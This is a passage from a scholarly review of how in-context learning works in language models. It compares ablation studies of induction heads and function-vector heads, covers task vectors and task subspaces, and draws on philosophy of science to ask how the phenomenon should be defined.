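Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method that does not require finding particular heads. They ran a model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the entire vector at the final arrow after a chosen layer. Then they ran the model on the real query and an arrow, without the demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one. The saved vector cannot contain the answer to the real query, because the model had not processed that query when the vector was saved.

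Inserting the task vector at each model's best layer retained about 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy on 18 tasks. Without the task vector or demonstrations, the models reached only 10 to 20% accuracy. Todd and colleagues had much less success with averages of whole vectors, which gave GPT-J an accuracy of 9.5% on their six tasks without demonstrations. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Todd and colleagues added the average to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and used layer 9 throughout this comparison.

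In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations in the prompt but inserted the vector of a different task. When the demonstrations were for picking the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time, even though its later layers could still attend to the demonstrations. But inserting the vector also erased the information earlier layers had gathered at the arrow, so the test mainly shows that later layers do not gather it again.

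These experiments show that a vector can be enough to make a model perform a task. Researchers have to remove heads to find out which ones a model needs when it answers an ordinary few-shot prompt.

### Removing heads from large models

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They used gradients to estimate how sensitive the loss on the right answer was to each head's output. Then they removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy on 14 datasets changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

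Bansal and colleagues also measured how well each head could find earlier occurrences of random tokens, the matching step of an induction head. The heads that did this well tended to be important for the datasets, especially in few-shot prompts. But the rankings of heads by importance for zero and one demonstration correlated almost as strongly (0.39) as those for one and five (0.41). Many important heads may therefore help to answer the questions with or without demonstrations. The overlap also does not show that few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads, because Bansal and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only those heads.

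Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest matching scores and replaced their outputs with average outputs, then compared this with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, a sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo", and four unrelated letters have the label "Bar". Removing the 1% of heads with the highest scores in Llama-3-8B, about ten heads, lowered accuracy with ten demonstrations from 91.3% to 59.7%, while removing random heads lowered it to 85.9%.

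The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B with ten demonstrations and 3% of its heads. Guessing is right half the time.

| Pattern for "Foo" | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| V D D D | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| X B V B X | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| A fruit and an animal | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

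In the last task, no demonstration contained the same pair of words as the query, so the model could not copy the label of an identical example.

Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of demonstrations on ordinary language tasks as accuracy with ten demonstrations minus accuracy with none. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing induction heads equal to 1% of all its heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On movie reviews, removing the induction heads pushed accuracy with demonstrations below accuracy without them. But on hate speech detection, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads.

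The column for the blocked pattern comes from a more precise intervention, which leaves the heads in place but stops them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This often did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually did more. Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads work by induction. But for the last token before an answer, the blocked tokens are the labels in the demonstrations, and the heads that build function vectors attend to these labels too. The intervention would therefore disable either mechanism.

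Crosbie and Shutova also acknowledge that such experiments cannot show that induction heads are the only mechanism.

### Removing one kind of head at a time

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models: four versions of GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and seven Pythia models, whose developers also published copies saved during training. They gave each head an induction score, which measured the matching step on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, which was the effect Todd and colleagues had defined.

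They classed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads, and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores as function-vector heads. In seven models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range by function-vector score. Removing heads with high induction scores could therefore also remove some that help build function vectors.

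To control for this, they skipped the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing heads by induction score, and skipped the top induction heads when removing heads by function-vector score. They removed between 1 and 20% of all heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations. They calculated the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so the heads were not selected on the test tasks.

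Without this control, removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot accuracy, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads. The two effects became more similar as more heads were removed, because the two sets increasingly overlapped. With the control, the results were:

| Measure | Induction heads removed | Function-vector heads removed |
|---|---|---|
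| Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters | About the same effect as random heads | Large drop |
| Fall in token loss from the 50th to the 500th token, models above 345 million parameters | Larger effect | Smaller effect |

The advantage of function-vector heads in few-shot accuracy grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects. For token loss, by contrast, the gap between them shrank as models got larger.

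Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning, especially in larger models. They think others had attributed it to induction heads mainly because they measured in-context learning differently, but also because the two kinds of head are correlated and the models studied were small.

Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so a difference in measures cannot explain the disagreement with them. The reason may be that they did not exclude function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads. It may also be their choice of tasks, since a model given a prompt with the labels "Foo" and "Bar" can always copy the right answer from the prompt. Repeating their experiment with the function-vector heads left in place would help distinguish these explanations.

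### Why the measure matters

Yin and Steinhardt measured the fall in token loss on 10,000 ordinary texts. Names and phrases often recur in such texts, and induction heads can copy them. Lists of solved examples are much rarer, so a head that helps mainly with those lists hardly affects the average. In a few-shot prompt about opposites, accuracy depends on a single word that the model usually cannot copy from the prompt.

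The subtraction in the score also hides any effect that is the same at both token positions. For example, removing a head might raise the loss by 0.1 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token. The model would be worse at both, but its score would not change. If function-vector heads help a model recognize the kind of text within the first 50 tokens, the score will miss much of their contribution.

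The two kinds of heads are also chosen by different criteria. A function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot answers, while an induction score measures where a head attends among random tokens. This favors function-vector heads when the test is few-shot accuracy, even if scoring and testing use separate tasks. The comparison is still informative because induction heads had been proposed as the main mechanism of few-shot learning. If they were, removing them should have lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

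*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also shows that the choice of criterion affects which heads are identified. It compares the heads with the largest effect on answers, the function-vector heads, with those that represent a concept in the same way across prompt formats. The two groups are in similar layers, but their top 20 heads barely overlap. The function-vector heads were still the influential ones when activations were transferred between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. A head can therefore represent a concept consistently without having much effect on the answer.

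### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt used saved copies of the Pythia models to follow the heads through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training.

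They suggest that induction heads may help a model develop function-vector heads. If so, a model could need induction heads to acquire few-shot learning even though it can do without them once trained. The idea does not explain the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training.

Yin and Steinhardt also consider an alternative, that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism and that their induction scores fall as they perform more functions. But removing only the function-vector heads with low induction scores still harmed few-shot accuracy considerably, which is hard to reconcile with this idea. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

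### When heads back each other up

An ablation can make a head look unimportant if another head takes over its function, a problem that Olsson and colleagues had already raised. The small effect of removing induction heads could therefore understate their importance. Suppose a model's few-shot accuracy falls from 80% to 78% without its induction heads, and to 50% without its function-vector heads. If the contributions were independent, removing both groups should leave about 48%. An accuracy of 20% would show that each group partly compensates when the other is removed.

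Yin and Steinhardt's experiments partly answer this objection. They removed up to 20% of all heads at once, which probably included any backup heads with similar induction scores. But they deliberately kept the top function-vector heads, which could have compensated for the loss. Induction heads clearly do not compensate well for the loss of function-vector heads, because accuracy fell when the function-vector heads were removed and the top induction heads remained. The results are therefore stronger evidence that few-shot accuracy depends on function-vector heads than that induction heads contribute nothing.

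### Copying words instead of tokens

Induction heads may also look less important because researchers identify them using random tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type, the concept-level induction head, which copies whole words or other units of meaning and works alongside the ordinary, token-level heads. During training, concept-level heads learn to attend to the last token of a multi-token word.

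Models need token-level heads to copy nonsense, which requires reproducing the exact tokens, and use concept-level heads for tasks such as translating single words. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. They conclude that concept-level heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning.

Yin and Steinhardt compute their induction score on random tokens, so it probably favors heads that copy literal tokens. Their finding that few-shot accuracy hardly depends on induction heads may therefore not apply to heads that perform induction on meanings.

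### Task subspaces

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, asked how much of a model's activations is needed to carry a task. Their theory starts from linear regression with $d$ coefficients. If related tasks differ in only $r$ directions, the coefficients of each task are

$$w=U\beta$$

where $U$ is a matrix whose $r$ columns give those directions, and $\beta$ contains $r$ numbers. A learner then needs to estimate only $r$ numbers instead of $d$. For ridge regression, Tang and colleagues prove that the prediction splits exactly into a regression on these $r$ coordinates and a leakage term, which arises when relevant and irrelevant parts of the inputs happen to correlate in the examples.

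The theorem does not show that language models work this way. If they do, a small subspace of a model's activations, meaning a limited set of directions, should carry most of the information about the task. Tang and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-3-8B with prompts that demonstrated relations from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. They corrupted the demonstrations and then restored only part of the original activations.

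Restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Restoring all the other dimensions instead recovered none of it. Inserting the corresponding part from a prompt about a different relation shifted the answers toward that relation. Random subspaces of the same size, and subspaces from other tasks, had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same general pattern.

The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary change of this size would have worked. But as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, changing a subspace can steer a model even if the model does not normally use that subspace for the task. They do not claim to have found the complete circuit, and their results concern families of related tasks.

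### Tasks that do not fit into one vector

Even for simple tasks, a single function vector often recovers only part of few-shot accuracy. With a function vector and no demonstrations, GPT-J gave the correct past tense 19.7% of the time. Two-step tasks can be harder still. When GPT-J had to name the opposite of the last word in a list, it was right 25% of the time with ten demonstrations and 2% with the function vector.

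Todd and colleagues tried to build vectors for tasks that combine two steps by adding and subtracting the vectors for simpler tasks. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they took the vector for giving the first country's capital, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. This gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations and 15% for a vector extracted from prompts for the whole task. The method did not work for every task. For translating the last word into French, the combined vector reached only 6%, compared with 45% for ten demonstrations.

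*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that such limits arise because a task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of those in the prompt. One demonstration may be enough to identify a familiar task, but it cannot specify many separate pairings. In linear attention, a single demonstration contributes a rank-1 matrix, which maps every input to a multiple of the same output vector. The paper reports that task vectors fail on bijection tasks, which pair the members of two sets one to one, and that inserting several vectors helps.

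Neither group had claimed that a single vector is enough for every task. Todd and colleagues said that function vectors do not fully explain in-context learning. Hendel and colleagues had tested only simple tasks with one-token answers and expected that complex tasks might need more than one vector. They also did not explain how a model builds or uses the vector.

Raj and Reddy tested a theory of depth on small regression transformers. They treat the information collected so far as a function vector that grows from layer to layer. This suggests that a vector taken from one layer could be enough for a simple task but lack information that later layers would have gathered for a harder one.

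## How the descriptions shaped the explanations

Researchers have described and explained in-context learning in several ways, but this variety doesn't show that each description determined which explanation its users would find. The table compares one study from each of eight lines of research. In several of these lines, the most decisive test came from another group.

| Study | Description | Measure | System studied | Explanation | Most decisive test |
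|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2020 | Adapting to a task, or recognizing it, from the prompt | Few-shot accuracy compared with zero-shot | Eight language models, up to GPT-3 | Skills from pretraining, applied to a task the model learns or recognizes | None at the time; later groups used wrong labels |
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | Doing a task after a few examples | Share of correct top answers | Small networks trained on invented documents | Bayesian inference about a hidden concept | Training on a single concept, which removed the ability |
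| Min and colleagues, 2022 | Doing a task from demonstrations | Score with random labels compared with correct ones | Six language models | Demonstrations mainly show the inputs, labels and format | Reversed and unfamiliar labels, which some larger models followed |
| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | Falling token loss along a text | Loss at the 50th token minus loss at the 500th | 34 transformers | Induction heads | Ablation, which traced most of the score to these heads in small models without feed-forward blocks |
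| Von Oswald and colleagues, 2022 | Learning a function from input-output pairs | Squared error on a new input | Small transformers trained on regression | Gradient descent inside the network | Comparison of weights, which matched in a single linear layer |
| Dai and colleagues, 2022 | Doing a task from demonstrations | Similarity between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning | Two GPT models | Implicit fine-tuning | The same comparison on untrained models, which scored as high on one measure |
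| Chan and colleagues, 2022 | Using examples in the sequence instead of labels stored in the weights | Accuracy on new characters | A transformer trained on labeled characters | Bursty training data with many rare classes | Changes to the data, which made the ability appear or disappear |
| Todd and colleagues, 2023 | Doing a task from demonstrations | Accuracy with a vector inserted | Language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters | A function vector that triggers the task | Ablation of the heads that carry it, which lowered few-shot accuracy |

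Studies that described in-context learning the same way explained it differently, so the description did not decide the explanation. Xie, Min, Dai, Todd and their colleagues all described it as doing a task from examples. Xie's group explained it as Bayesian inference, Min's by cues about inputs and format, Dai's as implicit fine-tuning, and Todd's by function vectors.

A group's explanation is somewhat easier to predict from the system it studied than from its description of in-context learning. Xie and colleagues trained networks on documents with hidden concepts and concluded that the networks infer those concepts. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on regression and found a regression algorithm in them. In both cases, the training data favored the kind of solution the researchers then found. These experiments could still have failed, and some predictions did, but their success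 is weaker evidence about networks trained on other data. Dai and colleagues are an exception, because they looked for gradient descent in models trained on ordinary text.

The descriptions could still have had a weaker influence, by determining which facts seemed to need an explanation.

### The disagreement over scale

The best evidence that the descriptions shaped the explanations is that the two main measures of in-context learning change differently with model size. In the GPT-3 paper, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats, from two-layer models to those with 13 billion parameters.

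These findings call for different explanations. For few-shot accuracy, the question is why larger models gain more from demonstrations. Induction heads alone cannot explain this, because even a two-layer model has them. But they are an obvious candidate for explaining why the score rises suddenly once, early in training, and then stays level, because they form during that rise in every model with more than one layer.

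Part of the disagreement comes from the measures used. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and context lowers the loss on the right one by 0.4 nats in both a small and a large model. The small model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and the large model's from 0.40 to 0.60. Only the large model now gets the question right, so accuracy would improve only for that model, even though the loss fell equally in both.

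Whether the score changes with model size also depends on which token positions it compares. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. At the first token, no model has any context to use, so size can make little difference to the loss. A score that compared the first token with the 500th should therefore increase with model size, much as few-shot accuracy does, even though the scores they found with other positions were nearly constant.

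The constant score thus depends on the measure used. Describing in-context learning as a fall in loss along a text is compatible with larger models making more use of context. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same description and found that loss falls more steeply in larger models when measured by ratios instead of differences. The same description can be measured in many ways, and the choice of measure can change what seems to need explaining.

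### The search for a learning algorithm

The name "in-context learning" may also have influenced the explanations. Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as an inner loop within the outer loop of pretraining. The outer loop runs a known learning algorithm, gradient descent, so it is natural to ask which algorithm the inner loop runs. Akyürek and colleagues asked this in the title of *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, and von Oswald and colleagues proposed gradient descent as an answer.

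Garg and colleagues' definition, introduced for regression, made the question more precise but narrower, because it left out instructions and the recognition of familiar tasks, which the GPT-3 paper had included. Their experiments could therefore show how a network learns a function, but not how often a language model does anything similar.

Researchers also had reasons other than the name to look for an algorithm. They had trained networks to learn with fixed weights since at least 2001. People concerned with AI safety had also speculated about *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network runs its own optimization procedure. Olsson and colleagues gave mesa-optimization as one reason to study in-context learning. If a model can learn or optimize while processing a prompt, its behavior after a long prompt is harder to predict from its training.

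The word "learning" also did not stop researchers from proposing other explanations. Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that prompts often locate a task the model already knows, and Xie and colleagues published a mathematical theory based on this idea the same year. Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognizes it. Different groups of theorists pursued each possibility, so the description is very unlikely to have decided between them.

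### Purpose, access and timing

Eight people, including Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, co-wrote both the GPT-3 paper and Olsson and colleagues' paper two years later. The second description was already available to them in 2020, when Kaplan and Sam McCandlish measured loss at each position. Olsson and colleagues name that research as the origin of their approach.

The purpose of the research had changed. In 2020, the GPT-3 researchers wanted a model that could do new tasks without the thousands of labeled examples that fine-tuning requires, and they pointed out that people often need only a short instruction or a couple of examples. Accuracy on standard tests was the obvious measure because it allowed a comparison with fine-tuned systems. Olsson and colleagues wanted to trace circuits, which they could do most reliably in models with a few layers. Such models would probably fail most of the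 GPT-3 tests with or without demonstrations, but their loss is clearly lower on later tokens in a text than on earlier ones.

Many of the same researchers changed both how they described in-context learning and how they explained it, which fits the claim that descriptions influence explanations. But they also switched to smaller models and new methods, and either change could account for the new explanation. The new methods may even have led them to the new description.

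Explanations also depended on what access researchers had to models. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a service without publishing its weights, so outsiders could change a prompt and record the answer, but they could not remove an attention head or copy an activation from one run to another. Much of the early research on GPT-3 therefore examined the wording, order and labels in prompts. Todd and colleagues later studied GPT-J and other models with public weights. They still described in-context learning as doing a task from demonstrations and measured accuracy, but they could also look for a representation of the task inside the network.

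Linear regression was also attractive because researchers can calculate the best possible answer to every problem, which they can't do for a task like judging a restaurant review. Even theorists who mainly wanted to explain demonstrations in ordinary language therefore had good reason to start with regression.

Some explanations also came before the descriptions they supposedly followed from. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021 by analyzing the weights of two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues then asked how much of in-context learning these heads could explain. Xie and colleagues likewise published their theory before Min and colleagues tested the effect of random labels in prompts.

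Results also changed the descriptions. Chan and colleagues distinguished only between in-context and in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues later needed a third category, "context-constrained in-weights learning", to describe a network whose strategy combined elements of both.

### How explanations can change a phenomenon

Philosophers of science disagree about when a new explanation should change the description of what it explains. Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena*, calls such a description a characterization. A characterization states a phenomenon's features and the conditions that produce or prevent it, but not its mechanism. For few-shot learning, the feature is that answers become more accurate, and the conditions are that the model is trained, its weights stay fixed, and its prompt contains demonstrations.

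William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argue that researchers often *reconstitute* a phenomenon, meaning that trying to explain it changes their idea of what needs explaining. They helped found the approach of explaining phenomena by the organized parts that produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes their book *Discovering Complexity*, first published in 1993, as the earliest clear statement of this approach.

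Research on induction heads is a good example of reconstitution. Kaplan and colleagues had described how loss falls over the course of a text mainly as a smooth curve, to be explained by language or model design. Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads through training and found that most of the fall between the 50th and 500th tokens develops in one short period of training. This sudden change then needed explaining too, and Reddy, and later Muşat and colleagues, developed theories of why the circuit forms so abruptly.

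Carl Craver and Lindley Darden warn of two errors in characterizing a phenomenon. *Lumping* treats phenomena with different mechanisms as one, and *splitting* treats one phenomenon as several. Craver's example of lumping is treating memory as a single phenomenon. A patient known as H.M. could not form new memories of events after surgery that removed his hippocampus, but he could still learn new tasks. Craver takes this as evidence that memory of events and memory of skills have different mechanisms and are therefore different phenomena.

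By this standard, "in-context learning" probably covers two phenomena. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did in models above 1 billion parameters, whereas removing induction heads reduced the fall in token loss more. The separation is incomplete, because some function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and removing either kind had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

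Colaço objects that a difference in mechanism is not enough to split one phenomenon into two. Two mechanisms can produce the same result under the same conditions, and a single description then still predicts correctly what will happen. For Colaço, finding a second mechanism is a reason to suspend judgment and do more experiments, and researchers should change the description only if it turns out to be wrong about the phenomenon's features or conditions.

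Colaço's main example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between nerve cells. Researchers found that different instances of it involved different receptors, so they investigated what triggers or blocks each instance, and how strong and lasting the effect is. One condition that the original description listed as a trigger turned out to prevent the effect. By 2018, leading researchers were confident in distinctions that they had treated as tentative in 1993. Colaço also disputes Craver's reading of H.M., arguing that the two kinds of memory could be distinguished by their behavior before anyone had explained either.

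So the two kinds of heads that Yin and Steinhardt found do not by themselves establish two kinds of in-context learning. The contrast over scale is more relevant because it concerns behavior, but it isn't conclusive either, since it depends partly on the choice of positions and on the difference between accuracy and loss. A change to the training text or the prompt that improved one ability and left the other unchanged would be stronger evidence. Without such evidence, Colaço's advice to suspend judgment seems right for the question of whether there are two kinds of in-context learning, though researchers already have good reason to keep the measures separate.

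Researchers may have made the opposite error with prompting and activation steering, splitting one phenomenon into two. Bigelow and colleagues treat both as ways of changing a model's belief in a hidden concept, and they could predict fairly well how many demonstrations a given amount of steering would replace. One explanation might therefore cover both. On Colaço's account, they could still be separate phenomena, because prompting requires changing the text and steering requires changing the activations.

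### A broader definition

*Reconstituting phenomena* distinguishes two ways researchers can redefine a phenomenon. They can divide it into its parts, as with the two kinds of heads, or describe it more abstractly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They propose that any task in which earlier observations help with later predictions involves some kind of in-context learning.

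Their definition compares two ideal predictors. One has access to the whole sequence so far, $o_1,\dots,o_t$. The other has only the current observation $o_t$ and the time $t$. A task calls for in-context learning if the first does better on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t))\bigr]<\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t,t))\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\pi^*$ is the best predictor possible with the given information. The paper prints the inequality in reverse, but its text makes clear that context should lower the loss.

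Suppose a network receives the word "heads" or "tails", with equal chances, and has to repeat it after a delay. The lowest possible loss is 0.69 nats without the earlier word and zero with it, so the task qualifies. The time is included to exclude tasks that don't require context, such as always producing the same ten letters in the same order, which a predictor can do if it knows its place in the sequence.

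By this definition, language is full of in-context learning. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a model has to use the plural "Boys" to predict "feed" rather than "feeds". Very simple networks could learn such agreement by 1991. A model has to combine several parts of a sentence to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that few-shot learning may have grown out of such everyday uses of context.

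They also include more advanced abilities that do not fit the pattern of input-output examples. A model can follow an instruction or play a role. It can continue a number series that combines a trend with seasonal changes, where nothing separates inputs from outputs. It sometimes solves problems better after seeing similar problems without their solutions, and it can learn later tasks in a prompt faster because it has already processed related ones.

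Lampinen and colleagues complain that most theoretical and mechanistic research has concentrated on learning from labeled examples. The table largely supports them, since six of its eight studies concentrated on learning from examples. The exceptions are Brown and colleagues, whose description also covered instructions, and Olsson and colleagues, whose description covered any use of context that lowers the loss. The clearest effect of the few-shot description was to influence which uses of a prompt researchers tried to explain, though it did not determine which explanation they found.

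Leaving out other uses of context matters if they rely on different mechanisms. Lampinen and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others that looked for function-vector heads using instructions instead of demonstrations. Most of the heads they found differed from those found with demonstrations, though some overlapped. An explanation based on demonstrations may therefore cover only a small part of how a model responds to instructions, which are now more commonly used than demonstrations.

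A broad definition could also help explain why few-shot learning fails. When a model keeps giving ordinary answers after demonstrations with reversed labels, other uses of context may be interfering, because the wording and format of the prompt suggest a familiar task even though the labels point to a new one. Researchers who study only the pairing of inputs and labels could easily miss this conflict.

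However, a broader definition doesn't always lead to broader experiments. Bigelow and colleagues accepted that few-shot learning is one part of a wider range of abilities, but their prompts still consisted of questions and answers, because this format let them count the demonstrations and measure the probability of "yes" or "no".

### Whether the term becomes too broad

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem to make the term meaningless. They reply that a model clearly learns something if it reads the definition of a new word and then uses the word correctly. They argue that this differs only slightly from a model learning from a text which new character owns which pet and using this to predict a later sentence.

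Each broadening of the term may be small, but together they can greatly extend its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues accept that even an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it using stored frequencies, shows a basic form of in-context adaptation. That basic form is not what surprised people about GPT-3. If "in-context learning" covers both, asking how it works is nearly the same as asking how models predict text, and no single mechanism is likely to explain that.

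They solve this by asking how far each ability generalizes. They distinguish what a model can learn from its context, in which formats it can learn it, and how flexibly it can apply it afterward. For example, a model that has learned a function on whole numbers might be able to apply it to fractions, transfer it to letters of the alphabet, or write code for it. These distinctions are more informative than the definition because they separate an n-gram model from a large language model, whereas the inequality describes only the task and not the network that performs it.

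In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean any adaptation to a given context. They complain that the popularity of transformers has narrowed the term to conditioning on the whole of a preceding text. They call in-context learning "non-parametric" in transformers, because attention can access every earlier token directly, and "parametric" in recurrent networks, which compress what they have read into a memory. They also count pretraining as in-context learning, with all the training data as its context.

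The definitions differ in what they include:

| Example | Task learning only | Brown and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues | Behrouz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations teach a new rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations identify a familiar task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An instruction asks for a translation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A surname becomes easier to predict after its first mention | No | No | Yes | Yes |
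| Pretraining changes the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

The complaint about transformers is partly justified. The explanations based on induction heads and function vectors rely on attention heads, so they cannot apply unchanged to networks that have none. But researchers also used the term "in-context learning" for other networks. Xie and colleagues reported it in LSTMs in 2021, and Chan and colleagues tested recurrent networks for it a year later. Earlier research on recurrent networks had called it "meta-learning".

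Behrouz and colleagues also deny that in-context learning is emergent in itself. They regard it as a direct consequence of designing a model so that some parts adapt quickly and others slowly or not at all. But they agree that it works well only if training has prepared the slow parts. Their disagreement with earlier researchers is therefore smaller than it sounds, because Brown and colleagues measured how well models did on particular tasks.

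Part of their argument is that attention itself solves a small learning problem. If $s_i$ is the weight that a head gives to the value $v_i$, its output is the vector $M$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i s_i\,\lVert v_i-M\rVert^2$$

The formula takes a weighted average of the values, so values of 10, 0 and 0 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 8. It is correct, but it applies to any softmax attention head, including one with random weights, so it cannot explain why one network learns from its demonstrations and another doesn't. Rewriting a prompt as a change to one layer's weights has the same weakness.

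Counting pretraining as in-context learning causes a bigger problem, because the experiments on fading depend on the contrast between using the context and using labels stored in the weights. If both count as in-context learning, researchers need new names to tell them apart. Behrouz and colleagues have a reason to play down the contrast, because they want to build models that keep learning after pretraining, with parts that update at different speeds. The boundary between training and use may disappear in such a model, but it remains useful for the pretrained models in the eight studies, whose weights stay fixed while they process a prompt.

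Lampinen and colleagues' definition keeps this boundary, though they call it somewhat arbitrary. The definition is useful for guiding what researchers study, but less useful for identifying a single thing to explain. Claims about a mechanism need a narrower term, such as learning a new rule from demonstrations, because evidence about one use of context may not apply to another. Finding that the same heads support pronouns, instructions and demonstrations would be a reason to explain them together. The limited overlap between the heads for instructions and those for demonstrations suggests that researchers should not assume the same heads support all three.
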